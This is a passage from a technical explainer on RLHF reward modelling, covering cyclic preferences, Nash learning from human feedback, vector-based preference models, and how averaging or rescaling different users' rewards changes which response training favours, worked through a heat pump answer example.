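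The identifier also has to be unique to one person. If it consists of only an age band and a region, many people share the same identifier, and their majority preferences can form a cycle.

Disagreement between people cannot fully explain some cycles. In any ranking of three responses, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true. If everyone has a consistent ranking, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. The same limit applies if each person's choices follow Bradley–Terry. In the 0.7 cycle the probabilities add up to 2.1, so either some people's preferences are inconsistent or the preference model is wrong.

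When the total is 2 or less, either source could be responsible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise labels are not enough to identify the types of people in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more responses are required.

Even a single judge's choices can combine several preference orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a language model's choices may come from combining orderings that are each consistent, and fits a mixture model that recovers them. If a person likewise wants different things at work and at home, adding the setting as an input could remove the cycle.

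### How often cycles occur

A judge that chose at random for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of outcomes are cyclic. Published rates for language models range from below 1% to nearly 25%.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared responses from three models at a time, averaging over both presentation orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of the quality gap, close to the rate that coin tosses would produce.

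*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges comparing summaries. Most of those cycles came from a few documents whose summaries differed only subtly, and the median document had none.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that weaker judges are more intransitive. A study cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* found a less regular relationship and traced 85–90% of violations to ties. Many of the measured cycles may therefore involve responses that the judge has no real preference between. In those cases, a scalar reward loses little by scoring the responses equally.

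Cycles are the most visible way preferences can depart from a scalar reward, but not the only one. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each comparison, on every pair among 80 responses. Only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cyclic. The paper also checked a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is favoured over B and B over C, the probability for A over C is at least as high as the larger of the other two. Every Bradley–Terry reward meets this condition, but JEV met it in only 80.2% of the triples checked. The heat pump example fails it too, because the brief answer beats the analogy less often than the detailed answer does. For this model, a scalar reward would usually predict which response is preferred but often get the strength of the preference wrong.

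Averaging over prompts can hide cycles. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, although the models' ranking still depended on which one was the baseline. In RLHF, a reward has to compare responses to the same prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove any cycles among those responses.

Cycles in human preferences are harder to measure because people do not always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice more often when their first preference was strong (73.9%) than when it was slight (58.6%).

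Random variation at this level would create many apparent cycles. A person who independently picks the favoured response with probability 0.8 each time would repeat an earlier choice 68% of the time. If that person has a consistent ranking of the responses and labels each pair once, 16% of triples will look cyclic. A cycle rate based on one human label per pair therefore cannot show that anyone has cyclic preferences. Researchers need repeated judgments of the same pairs to estimate the underlying probabilities.

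### Training on comparisons as a game

If a scalar reward would lose too much, a developer can train on the comparisons directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game between two policies. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Such a policy always exists, and when both players use it they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching to another policy.

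In the 0.7 cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C each a third of the time. This mixture wins exactly half the time against any opponent, whereas a policy that always writes C loses 70% of the time to one that always writes B.

In practice, each player also pays a penalty for departing from the base policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this version has a single equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(P(y over π)/τ) / Z,

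where P(y over π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. This is the ordinary RLHF solution with the average win probability as the reward and the policy's own responses as the comparators. Nash learning thus still gives each response one number, but the number depends on the policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with a concept from game theory called the quantal response equilibrium.

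The equilibrium policy still depends on the base policy. Suppose the base policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy writes A about 58% of the time, B 8% and C 34%. C's share rises because C beats A, the most common response. Reducing τ towards zero moves all three shares towards one third.

Policies that train against their latest versions can circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that uses a blend of the current policy and the base policy as the opponent. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. This is useful for language models because, with many game-solving methods, only the average of past policies converges, and storing those policies takes a lot of memory.

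In tests on summarising posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the best of six Nash-MD settings beat a policy trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, and the worst beat it 28.4% of the time. A policy trained only against responses from the base policy beat the base policy 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF policy only 14.8% of the time, so a high win rate against one weak policy was a poor measure of quality.

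Munos and colleagues caution that this was not a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models and the settings were not tuned for each. The experiment also did not measure how cyclic the preferences were.

They also argue for the method on grounds of diversity. In a population with a majority cycle, a small change in the share of each type of user can change which response has the highest scalar reward. A policy that always picks the top response then switches completely, while the Nash policy changes only slightly. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF reduces this contrast because it lets a tiny difference in reward shift the probabilities only a little. Halpern and colleagues also credit Nash learning with an optimal welfare guarantee.

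### Responses as vectors

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles, and processing both responses together for every pair takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which processes each response once and returns a vector instead of a score. K responses take K passes through the language model, and the logit for any pair can then be computed from their vectors with simple arithmetic.

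In the smallest version, each response is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the logit for one response over another is λ times the sine of the angle between them. Swapping the responses reverses the angle and flips the sign, so the swap condition holds. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, and with λ = 0.978 each logit is 0.847, which reproduces the 0.7 cycle. Larger versions sum the logits from several planes, and with enough planes they can represent any table of logits that satisfies the swap condition.

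With a limited number of planes, however, even simple rankings can be hard to represent. Suppose a fourth response should beat all three members of the cycle. In one plane, its arrow would have to be less than 180 degrees ahead of each of the other three, which is impossible because no half of the circle contains all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that more planes help, but that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which no response can be represented as beating every member.

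Their solution is to add an ordinary scalar reward to the vector model:

logit of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic term(y, y′).

This builds a split like HodgeRank's into the preference model. A developer who needs a scalar can keep r and drop the cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, the combined model improved on both Bradley–Terry and the purely vector-based model. Huang and colleagues highlight a gain of 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. They single out the combined model's results on ties, so better handling of near-equal responses may explain part of the improvement.

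*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses a vector-based model with GRPO. The method, GPRL, samples eight responses to a prompt. It averages each response's score against the other seven and divides by the standard deviation, separately in each plane. The response's advantage is the weighted sum of these values across the planes. A controller reduces the weight of any plane that starts to dominate during training.

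They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges responses against a reference and the win rate includes a correction for length:

| Training method | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | 41.92% |
| GPRL with one plane | 44.21% |
| GPRL with three planes, normalised together | about 52.5% |
| GPRL with three planes, normalised separately | 56.51% |

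GPRL also beat GRPO on three other benchmarks, including MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69). Its AlpacaEval responses averaged 1,600 tokens against 1,893, so longer responses do not explain its win on that benchmark.

Cycles probably don't explain much of this gain. One plane is enough to represent a cycle, yet the one-plane version beat GRPO by only 2.3 points. In the version with joint normalisation, apart from the controller's adjustments, each response's reward is proportional to its average logit against the other samples. This is an ordinary conversion to a scalar, yet it kept about 10 of the 14.6 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using a richer preference model than for avoiding a scalar. They also come from one base model and one set of preference data, and Umer and colleagues note that the method amplifies any biases in its preference model.

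### The statistical case for a scalar

A scalar reward can be more accurate than a general preference model when data are limited. A comparison of A with B changes the estimated reward of A, and therefore the prediction for A against every other response. In a model with no such structure, the comparison changes only the prediction for A against B.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out the size of this advantage in a simple case. There are K responses, and each pair gets n labels. One method estimates each pair's probability from its own n labels. The other fits a reward to each response using its comparisons with all K − 1 others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any pair's probability is at most

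√(ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n) for separate pairs, and

√(2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / nK²) for the scalar.

The first bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of K. For 16 responses, 20 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are 0.46 and 0.19. The largest error matters because training pushes the policy toward responses that the model overrates. An unrestricted model may therefore leave larger errors for the policy to exploit.

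The calculation compares upper limits on the errors rather than the errors themselves. It assumes that a scalar reward generates the true preferences and that the unrestricted method learns nothing about one pair from another. Real preference models share a network across pairs, and in the experiment by Hong and colleagues the pairwise model was far more accurate than the Bradley–Terry one.

A cycle gives the scalar a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. In the 0.7 cycle, a scalar fitted to all three pairs predicts 0.5 for each, so it is wrong by 0.2. The error bound for estimating each pair separately falls to 0.2 at about 60 labels per pair (again with δ = 0.05). A single user will rarely label one pair of responses that many times, so a user-conditioned model has to share information across pairs, prompts and users. A scalar for each user is one way to do this.

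Formenti and colleagues also show that optimisation can expose a preference model's mistakes. They trained two policies to write pairs of responses on which five preference models disagreed. In 9.6% of the pairs, disagreement was high and the models' average prediction contradicted the judge that supplied their training labels, compared with 4.4% for untrained policies. They did not run the same search against scalar rewards, so the experiment does not show which type of model is safer to optimise.

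Some developers choose a scalar reward knowing that preferences can be cyclic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes its Bradley–Terry reward as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. Its data pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This removes labelling mistakes, but it can also remove evidence of a real cycle before any preference model can learn it.

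## Why different users' rewards cannot simply be added

Suppose a scalar reward fits each user's choices well. Averaging the users' rewards for each response gives the mean reward, which no longer depends on a particular user. However, comparisons don't determine the zero point of each user's reward, and they measure the reward in a unit that can differ between users. This difference in units matters for the average, although the zero points often don't.

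### What comparisons reveal about one user

The zero point of a user's rewards is arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. If a user's favourite answer about heat pumps has a reward of 3 and their favourite answer about income tax has a reward of 1, we can't conclude that the user is happier with the heat pump answer.

The unit is easier to miss, because the usual Bradley–Terry formula hides it. Suppose a user values response y at v(y), and random noise of size s affects each choice. Then

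P(y over y′) = σ((v(y) − v(y′))/s).

The usual formula sets s to 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows by deriving it from a more general model. The fitted reward is therefore v/s, the user's values measured in units of that user's own choice noise. The same ambiguity arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits personal weights for several reward features. Multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper fixes the unit by convention, requiring the weights to add up to 1.

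*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every reward difference. A labeller who picked the better option 90% of the time would then pick it only 75% of the time.

In the heat pump example, the users who prefer the detailed answer have a reward difference of −4, against +1 for the majority. They may care four times as much about the choice, or they may care equally and have a quarter of the noise in their choices. Both explanations predict that they pick the brief answer about 2% of the time, so more comparisons wouldn't show which is right.

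Researchers interpret consistency in a user's choices differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, treat users whose choices hardly vary as the ones who care most or have the most informed opinions. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give everyone the same reward and multiply it by a personal scale, which they interpret as rationality or expertise. A negative scale indicates a non-expert or even adversarial labeller. Because the two heat pump groups disagree, one would need a negative scale, and a difference in taste would look like bad judgment. Liu and colleagues can separate the scale from the reward only by assuming that part of the scale is known.

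*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that reward, attention and habit can explain the same comparisons equally well. For example, Bradley–Terry scores perfectly fit the choices of a user who picks concise answers out of habit, even if that user would choose differently after careful thought.

A developer can even vary the unit of reward between pairs. In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's logit by a scale that is small for ambiguous preferences and large for clear ones. In one illustration, they limit the scale to between 0.1 and 5. With those limits, a logit of 1 could become a reward difference of 0.1, and a logit of −4 could become a difference of −20. They report better policies on robot control tasks, so a reward can evidently be useful for training without measuring how much anyone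 cares.

### Users who never contradict themselves

Suppose a user compares the same two answers ten times and picks the brief one nine times. The best-fitting reward difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the user picks it all ten times, there is no best fit, because a larger difference always makes the labels more likely.

*ResponseRank* (2025) cites the general condition for Bradley–Terry scores to have a finite best fit that is unique up to a constant. If an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison, it must be possible to get from every response to every other by following the arrows. A user whose choices always follow a strict ranking never meets this condition.

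In the heat pump example, a user from the minority chooses the detailed answer with probability 0.982, so 20 independent labels from that user would all agree about 70% of the time. For a user from the majority, the chance is 0.2%. When all the labels agree, the size of the fitted reward depends on the regularisation or on when training stops. Averaging rewards across users then makes the user's influence on the result depend on these training choices too. Sharing a network across users can keep the rewards finite, but other people's labels then partly determine the unit of this user's reward.

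### When the zero point matters

The mean reward is the sum of w(u) · r(x, y, u) over users, where w(u) is the weight of user u. Adding a constant b(u) to all of a user's rewards adds w(u) · b(u) to the mean reward of every response, which has no effect on training. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, likewise observes that utilitarianism requires common units to add people's utilities, but not common zero points.

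Averaging users' rewards works only if each user's weight is the same for every response. Suppose two users prefer response A to response B by one point, but the first user's rewards are 1 and 0 and the second user's are 11 and 10. The averages are 6 for A and 5 for B. If the developer leaves out the second user's reward for A, perhaps because the model is uncertain about it, the averages become 1 and 5. B now has the higher average, although both users prefer A.

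Offsets also matter if the developer maximizes the worst-off user's reward instead of the average. Harsanyi notes that this rule, maximin, requires utility levels to be comparable across people. In the heat pump example, we could set the detailed answer's reward to zero for every user. The lowest reward for the brief answer is then −4, so the detailed answer wins. If we set the brief answer's reward to zero instead, the lowest reward for the detailed answer is −1, and the brief answer wins.

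Offsets can also affect a policy trained across users. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the offset if the developer scores the whole group for one user. If the developer scores each response for a different random user, the offsets remain. They cancel over many samples, but they make each update noisier and inflate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. In tasks that give a reward at every step, an offset can also lead the policy to prolong the task or end it early.

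### Two units, two winners

The mean reward of the brief answer minus that of the detailed answer is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5,

so the detailed answer wins. Now rescale each user's rewards so that the best and worst answers are one point apart. The majority's difference stays at +1 and the minority's becomes −1, which gives

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4,

and the brief answer wins. If the base policy writes both answers equally often and the KL weight is 0.1, the trained policy writes the brief answer 0.7% of the time with the original units and 98.2% of the time with the rescaled ones.

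The same preference model is consistent with both results, because rescaling a user's values and noise together leaves every prediction unchanged. The winner depends on the ratio of the two groups' noise. If s₁ is the majority's noise and s₂ the minority's, the average difference in value is 0.7s₁ − 1.2s₂. The detailed answer wins only if this difference is negative, which requires the minority's noise to be more than 58% of the majority's.

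A developer can make this choice without noticing, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation, usually thought of as a way to stabilise training, can change which answer training favours. Suppose we train one policy for everyone, score each group of samples for a single user, and half the samples in each group are brief. Suppose also that 70% of the groups are scored for users in the majority, who prefer brief answers. With the division, the brief answer has an advantage of +1 in the majority's groups and −1 in the minority's, so the average is +0.4 and training favours the brief answer. Without it, the advantages are +0.5 and −2, so the average is −0.25 and training favours the detailed answer.

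### The dispute over comparing people

Long before RLHF, economists argued about whether utility can be compared between people. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes Lionel Robbins's view in the 1930s that such comparisons are unscientific because no one can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi replied that people make them constantly, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He proposed estimating everyone's utility with a single function whose inputs include the person's circumstances and psychological characteristics. He expected errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but thought a mistaken comparison could still be meaningful.

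A user-conditioned reward is a single function that takes the user as an input, but developers fit it to choices that each person makes separately. Those choices contain no information about whether one person is more satisfied than another.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that is often used to justify adding utilities. Greaves sets out its conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory, and the overall ranking must respect unanimous preferences. If these conditions hold, the overall ranking is a sum of individual utilities on suitably chosen scales. The theorem leaves open how to choose the weights, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes, and a developer needs to know this to add different users' rewards.

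Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities inferred from gambles need not measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale until decision theory supplied one, so the disagreement is mostly about words. Her defence concerns the scale for a single person and doesn't provide a way to compare two people's well-being.

There is an ethical argument for using choice noise as the unit. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth took it as a first principle that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is equal for everyone. Ng derives this from a weaker principle: a change is an improvement if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) also uses just noticeable differences as a common unit, and its 2016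 version sets each person's weight to the inverse of that person's just noticeable difference.

Dividing a user's values by their choice noise is a similar operation, so this argument gives some support to the unscaled mean reward and the detailed answer. The argument is less convincing for labelling data, where noise depends on more than how finely someone can tell two pleasures apart. Labellers who are tired, hurried or new to the subject choose less consistently, so the mean reward gives them less influence, however much they care.

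### Anchors and ranges

A developer can fix the zero point by giving one response the same reward for every user. Aouad and colleagues do this by assuming an "outside option" with a utility of 0 for everyone. This doesn't fix the unit, so they also assume that everyone has the same amount of choice noise.

Their own example depends heavily on that assumption. In it, 70% of users prefer one option by 1 and the other 30% oppose it by M. They say that as M grows, choosing the majority's option does arbitrarily large harm to the population. Raising M from 3 to 10 lowers the option's mean reward from −0.2 to −2.3, and lowers the probability that a user in the minority picks it from 4.7% to 0.005%. The claim of arbitrarily large harm therefore depends on treating a drop in how often minority users pick the option, even when it is already rare, as evidence that they dislike it more strongly.

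Two fixed quality thresholds can set both the zero point and the unit of a reward scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for whether a response exceeds each threshold. It assumes that a response's reward follows a normal distribution and proves that the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower one 98% of the time and the upper one still 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.5. A developer could collect such labels from each user, but would have to assume that the thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", represent the same levels of satisfaction for everyone.

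The rescaling that made the brief answer win is known as relative utilitarianism, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) defines as scaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 over all the alternatives, then adding. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects reasons for scaling utilities this way. Doing so gives everyone an equal say, measures what share of their best possible outcome each person gets, and stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating. Labellers can't report huge numbers in a comparison, but they can pick the same side every time, which has much the same effect on a mean reward.

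Scaling every user's rewards to the same range gives a user who chooses the brief answer 52% of the time, and barely distinguishes the two answers, as much influence as one who chooses it 98% of the time. The ranges also depend on which alternatives the developer includes, so relative utilitarianism violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose we add a rude answer to the heat pump example. The majority gives it a reward 3 points lower than the detailed answer, and the minority gives it the same reward as the brief one. The majority's range grows from 1 to 4, which shrinks their rescaled preference for the brief answer over the detailed one to 0.25. The average difference is now 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.125, so adding an answer that nobody wants makes the detailed answer win. In RLHF, the alternatives are the responses the developer happens to sample, so the winner can depend on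 that sample.

Aziz also mentions Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so their units don't matter. If each user's less preferred answer counts as zero, the policy that maximises Nash welfare gives the brief answer 70% of the time and the detailed one 30%, however strongly either group feels. But the product depends on the whole policy, so it doesn't assign a reward to each response.

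### Average win probabilities

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) wanted a common reward scale for training a policy that takes the user as an input, because the learned rewards varied greatly in size between users. Their method replaces each option's reward with its average probability of beating other options in the data, which puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

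Their illustration of the scale problem shows a change of offset instead. They point out that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a preference for the first option as well as rewards of 50 and 0 do, but the gap is 50 in both cases. Comparing rewards of 100 and 0 with rewards of 50 and 0 would show a difference in scale. Labels can't detect that difference in practice, because both gaps predict the same choice with near certainty.

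Poddar and colleagues found that win probabilities led to more successes on a maze task than raw rewards or two other ways of scaling them. Dividing each user's rewards by that user's average reward did very badly, which they attribute to biased estimates. This division also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. An average near zero makes the scaled rewards very large, and a negative average reverses their ranking.

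For the heat pump answers, we can use an equal mix of the two as comparators. The three ways of combining users then give:

| Reward | Majority: brief minus detailed | Minority: brief minus detailed | Average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | +1 | −4 | −0.5 | Detailed |
| Each user's range scaled to 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | Brief |
| Average win probability | +0.231 | −0.482 | +0.017 | Brief, narrowly |

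Because win probabilities level off near 0 and 1, the minority's preference counts about twice as much as the majority's, compared with four times in the mean reward. This limits the influence of very consistent users, but the result still depends on choice noise, because a user who cares a great deal but chooses erratically gets win probabilities close to 0.5.

### Calibrating with ratings

Ratings contain information that comparisons lack, but people also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this using PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored responses from 0 to 100. PEBS starts from a single reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fits a line for each rater:

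predicted rating = slope × reward + offset.

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is B/(B + V), where B is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of the estimate. If V equals B for someone with 10 ratings, the weight is 0.5. With 40 ratings, V is a quarter as large and the weight is 0.8.

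Across 1,394 raters, the root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater and no shrinkage, and 23.33 with PEBS, which is 8.58% lower than with one line. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. With fixed weights, offsets add the same amount to every response's mean reward, so most of the improvement would not change which response has the highest average.

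PEBS also can't represent the disagreement in the heat pump example. All raters share one underlying reward, and a personal line with a positive slope preserves its ranking, so both groups would get the same favourite. For the same reason, the personal lines didn't change the accuracy of predicting which response a rater prefers, which was 68.34% with and without them.

A developer who wants to average the ratings still has to decide whether a steep slope means that the rater uses more of the scale or cares more. Dividing by the slope assumes the first, while leaving it in assumes the second.

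Shrinkage also pulls estimates furthest towards the average for people who have given few ratings. PEBS outperforms a single line shared by all raters only for those who have given at least five ratings, and it increased the error for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that if the people with few ratings come mainly from underrepresented groups, the method will pull their estimates towards everyone else's, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters when unusual preferences matter to the decision.

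## Which user the reward assumes

A developer can avoid combining different users' rewards by using the same user input for every comparison. The preference model then returns one probability for each pair of responses, and any of the earlier conversions turns those probabilities into a scalar reward. The input determines which user the reward assumes, and it may represent a real person, an average of many people, or no one.

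| User input | Whose preferences the reward reports |
|---|---|
| A real user's identifier | That user's |
| A description or the name of a group | Those of the people who gave labels under that description |
| The mean of all users' embeddings | The average user's, if the reward is linear in the embedding; otherwise possibly nobody's |
| A generic embedding trained on everyone's labels | The labellers' as a group, weighted by how many labels each gave |
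| The centre of the prior over latent users | A typical user's, according to the model |
| A random draw from that prior | One simulated user's |
| Nothing | The labellers' as a group, if training included empty inputs; otherwise unpredictable |

The last row depends on training because a model that has always received a user input has not learned to treat an empty one as "anyone". It will still return a probability, but no labels support that probability.

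### A real user or a group

A real user's identifier is the easiest input to interpret. The model has learned from this person's labels, and the developer doesn't have to compare rewards between people. But every other user gets a policy trained to this person's taste.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, appeals to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet four conditions at once: the combined ranking is transitive, it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks two options without regard to any others, and it does not always follow one person. Using one user's identifier meets the first three conditions if that user's preferences are transitive, but violates the fourth. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, because it concerns rankings of discrete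 options and RLHF optimises continuous rewards.

The input can also name a group. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained language models on Reddit questions and comments, placing the name of the forum (the subreddit) before each question. Forums on the same subject can have different standards. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with cited sources, while r/History does not. They treated one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received at least twice as many upvotes. The "user" that a forum's name identifies is therefore already an average over that forum's voters.

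When Kumar and colleagues gave the model the wrong subreddit name, its answers got worse. So a developer who needs a neutral input can't pick a subreddit name at random and expect the model to ignore it.

### The mean of the embeddings

Averaging every user's embedding looks like a way to represent everyone with one input. It works exactly if the reward is linear in the embedding, as in the model that Barreto and colleagues propose. Their network computes a list of features φ(x, y) for each response, and each user has a vector of weights w(u) for those features:

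r(x, y, u) = φ(x, y) · w(u).

The features φ(x, y) don't depend on the user, so the average of φ(x, y) · w(u) over users is the dot product of φ(x, y) and the average of w(u). A single call with the mean vector therefore gives the mean reward. This reward favours the detailed heat pump answer by 0.5. It still depends on the units of each user's reward.

Li and colleagues describe two ways to give a reward model a user embedding. One multiplies the embedding by the network's final representation of the response, which makes the reward linear in the embedding. The other puts the embedding before the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. The embedding then passes through every layer of the network, so the reward isn't linear in it, and the reward at the mean embedding can differ from the mean reward by any amount.

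Two opposed groups show how badly this can go. Suppose the embedding is a single number e. Half the users are at e = 1 and like brief answers, and the other half are at e = −1 and like detailed ones. Both groups dislike a third answer, giving it a reward of −1 compared with a reference answer that everyone scores at 0. The model could have learned this reward for the third answer:

−1 + k(1 − e²).

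At e = 1 and e = −1 the second term disappears, so every value of k fits the labels equally well. At the mean, e = 0, the reward is −1 + k. If k is 4, the reward is 3, and training favours an answer that every real user dislikes. More labels from the same users wouldn't correct this, because none of those users has an embedding of 0.

The danger is smaller if some users' embeddings lie between the groups, since their labels constrain the model there. A developer can test for the problem by scoring sample responses at the mean embedding and comparing these scores with the average of the rewards at the users' own embeddings.

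Linearity removes this error, but the mean user may still not match any real user. In the heat pump example, the mean user slightly prefers the detailed answer, a preference that neither group has. Gârbacea makes the same point with a diagram where the pooled reward falls in a nearly empty region between clusters of users. The diagram is schematic, so it doesn't show how often real users form such clusters.

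A developer who wants a typical but real person could use the known user whose embedding is closest to the mean. The model has labels from that person, so its predictions for them are based on some data. If users form two separate groups, however, this method selects someone from whichever group lies closer to the mean.

### A generic embedding

Li and colleagues' Personalized RLHF represents an unknown user by e0, the part of the embedding that all users share, with no personal offset.

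Training uses every label twice, first with the labeller's own embedding and then with e0. In the version for reward models, the loss for one labelled pair is

−α ln σ(r(chosen, u) − r(rejected, u)) − (1 − α) ln σ(r(chosen, e0) − r(rejected, e0)),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is the ordinary RLHF loss with the identifier removed, so the reward at e0 approximates the pooled reward. The only difference is that it shares a network with the personal rewards. Since the model trains on e0 directly, this input avoids the gap in the data that can make a mean embedding unreliable.

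Without the second term, the labels wouldn't determine e0, because adding any vector to e0 and subtracting it from every offset leaves all the known users' embeddings unchanged. Li and colleagues tested this case by setting α to 1 in a version of the method that trains a language model directly on preferences. Accuracy on labellers the model had not seen fluctuated wildly during training but ended at 54.9%, close to the 55.3% reached with α = 0.5. e0 also need not equal the mean of the users' embeddings, because nothing forces the offsets to average zero.

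In an experiment by Li and colleagues, e0 reflected the majority's preference on a matter where users disagreed, although their paper describes it as capturing what users have in common, on matters such as factuality and safety. They took comparisons of summaries from ten labellers and replaced the real choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. With personal embeddings, the trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. With e0, it wrote long summaries, about as long as those from ordinary training without identifiers.

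The mean embedding and the generic embedding come from the same users and both look neutral, but they can favour different answers. If everyone in the heat pump example gives the same number of labels, the brief answer wins 51.7% of them. The generic embedding fits that percentage, which corresponds to a reward difference of +0.07 in favour of the brief answer. In a linear model, the mean embedding gives a difference of −0.5, which favours the detailed answer.

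### The prior over latent users

Variational Preference Learning (Poddar and colleagues) infers a distribution over a latent vector z for each user, and a penalty during training keeps that distribution close to a fixed prior. If a user has supplied no comparisons, the model must rely on the prior alone.

A developer can then use the centre of the prior, which is the zero vector for a standard normal prior. The penalty pulls users towards the centre, so the model may have more data there than midway between two groups of unconstrained embeddings. But if the groups disagree strongly, the labels push their vectors apart despite the penalty, and the centre can have as little data near it as the mean in the two-group example.

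The alternative is to draw z at random. If the developer draws z once and keeps it throughout training, the reward represents one simulated user. Drawing a new z for each prompt trains the policy on the rewards of many simulated users. If the policy doesn't receive z, its updates follow the mean reward over the prior, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards for each draw, as GRPO does. Poddar and colleagues instead give z to the policy as well, so it learns a different behaviour for each simulated user.

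Averaging over draws represents the real population only if the simulated users resemble real users and each kind appears as often as it does in that population. The penalty encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. A developer who has embeddings for real users can avoid the problem by sampling from those embeddings instead.

### The typical user and the population

Even a well-chosen typical user makes different choices from the population as a whole. Suppose the users' reward differences between two responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The user at the mean chooses the first response with probability σ(1) = 0.73. About 69% of users have a positive difference, so they are more likely than not to choose that response. But if we ask randomly picked users to choose once each, only about 65% of them choose it.

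The last percentage is lower because probabilities saturate. A user at +5 is nearly certain to choose the first response, while a user at −3, equally far below the mean, chooses it only 5% of the time. Their average probability is 0.52, well below 0.73.

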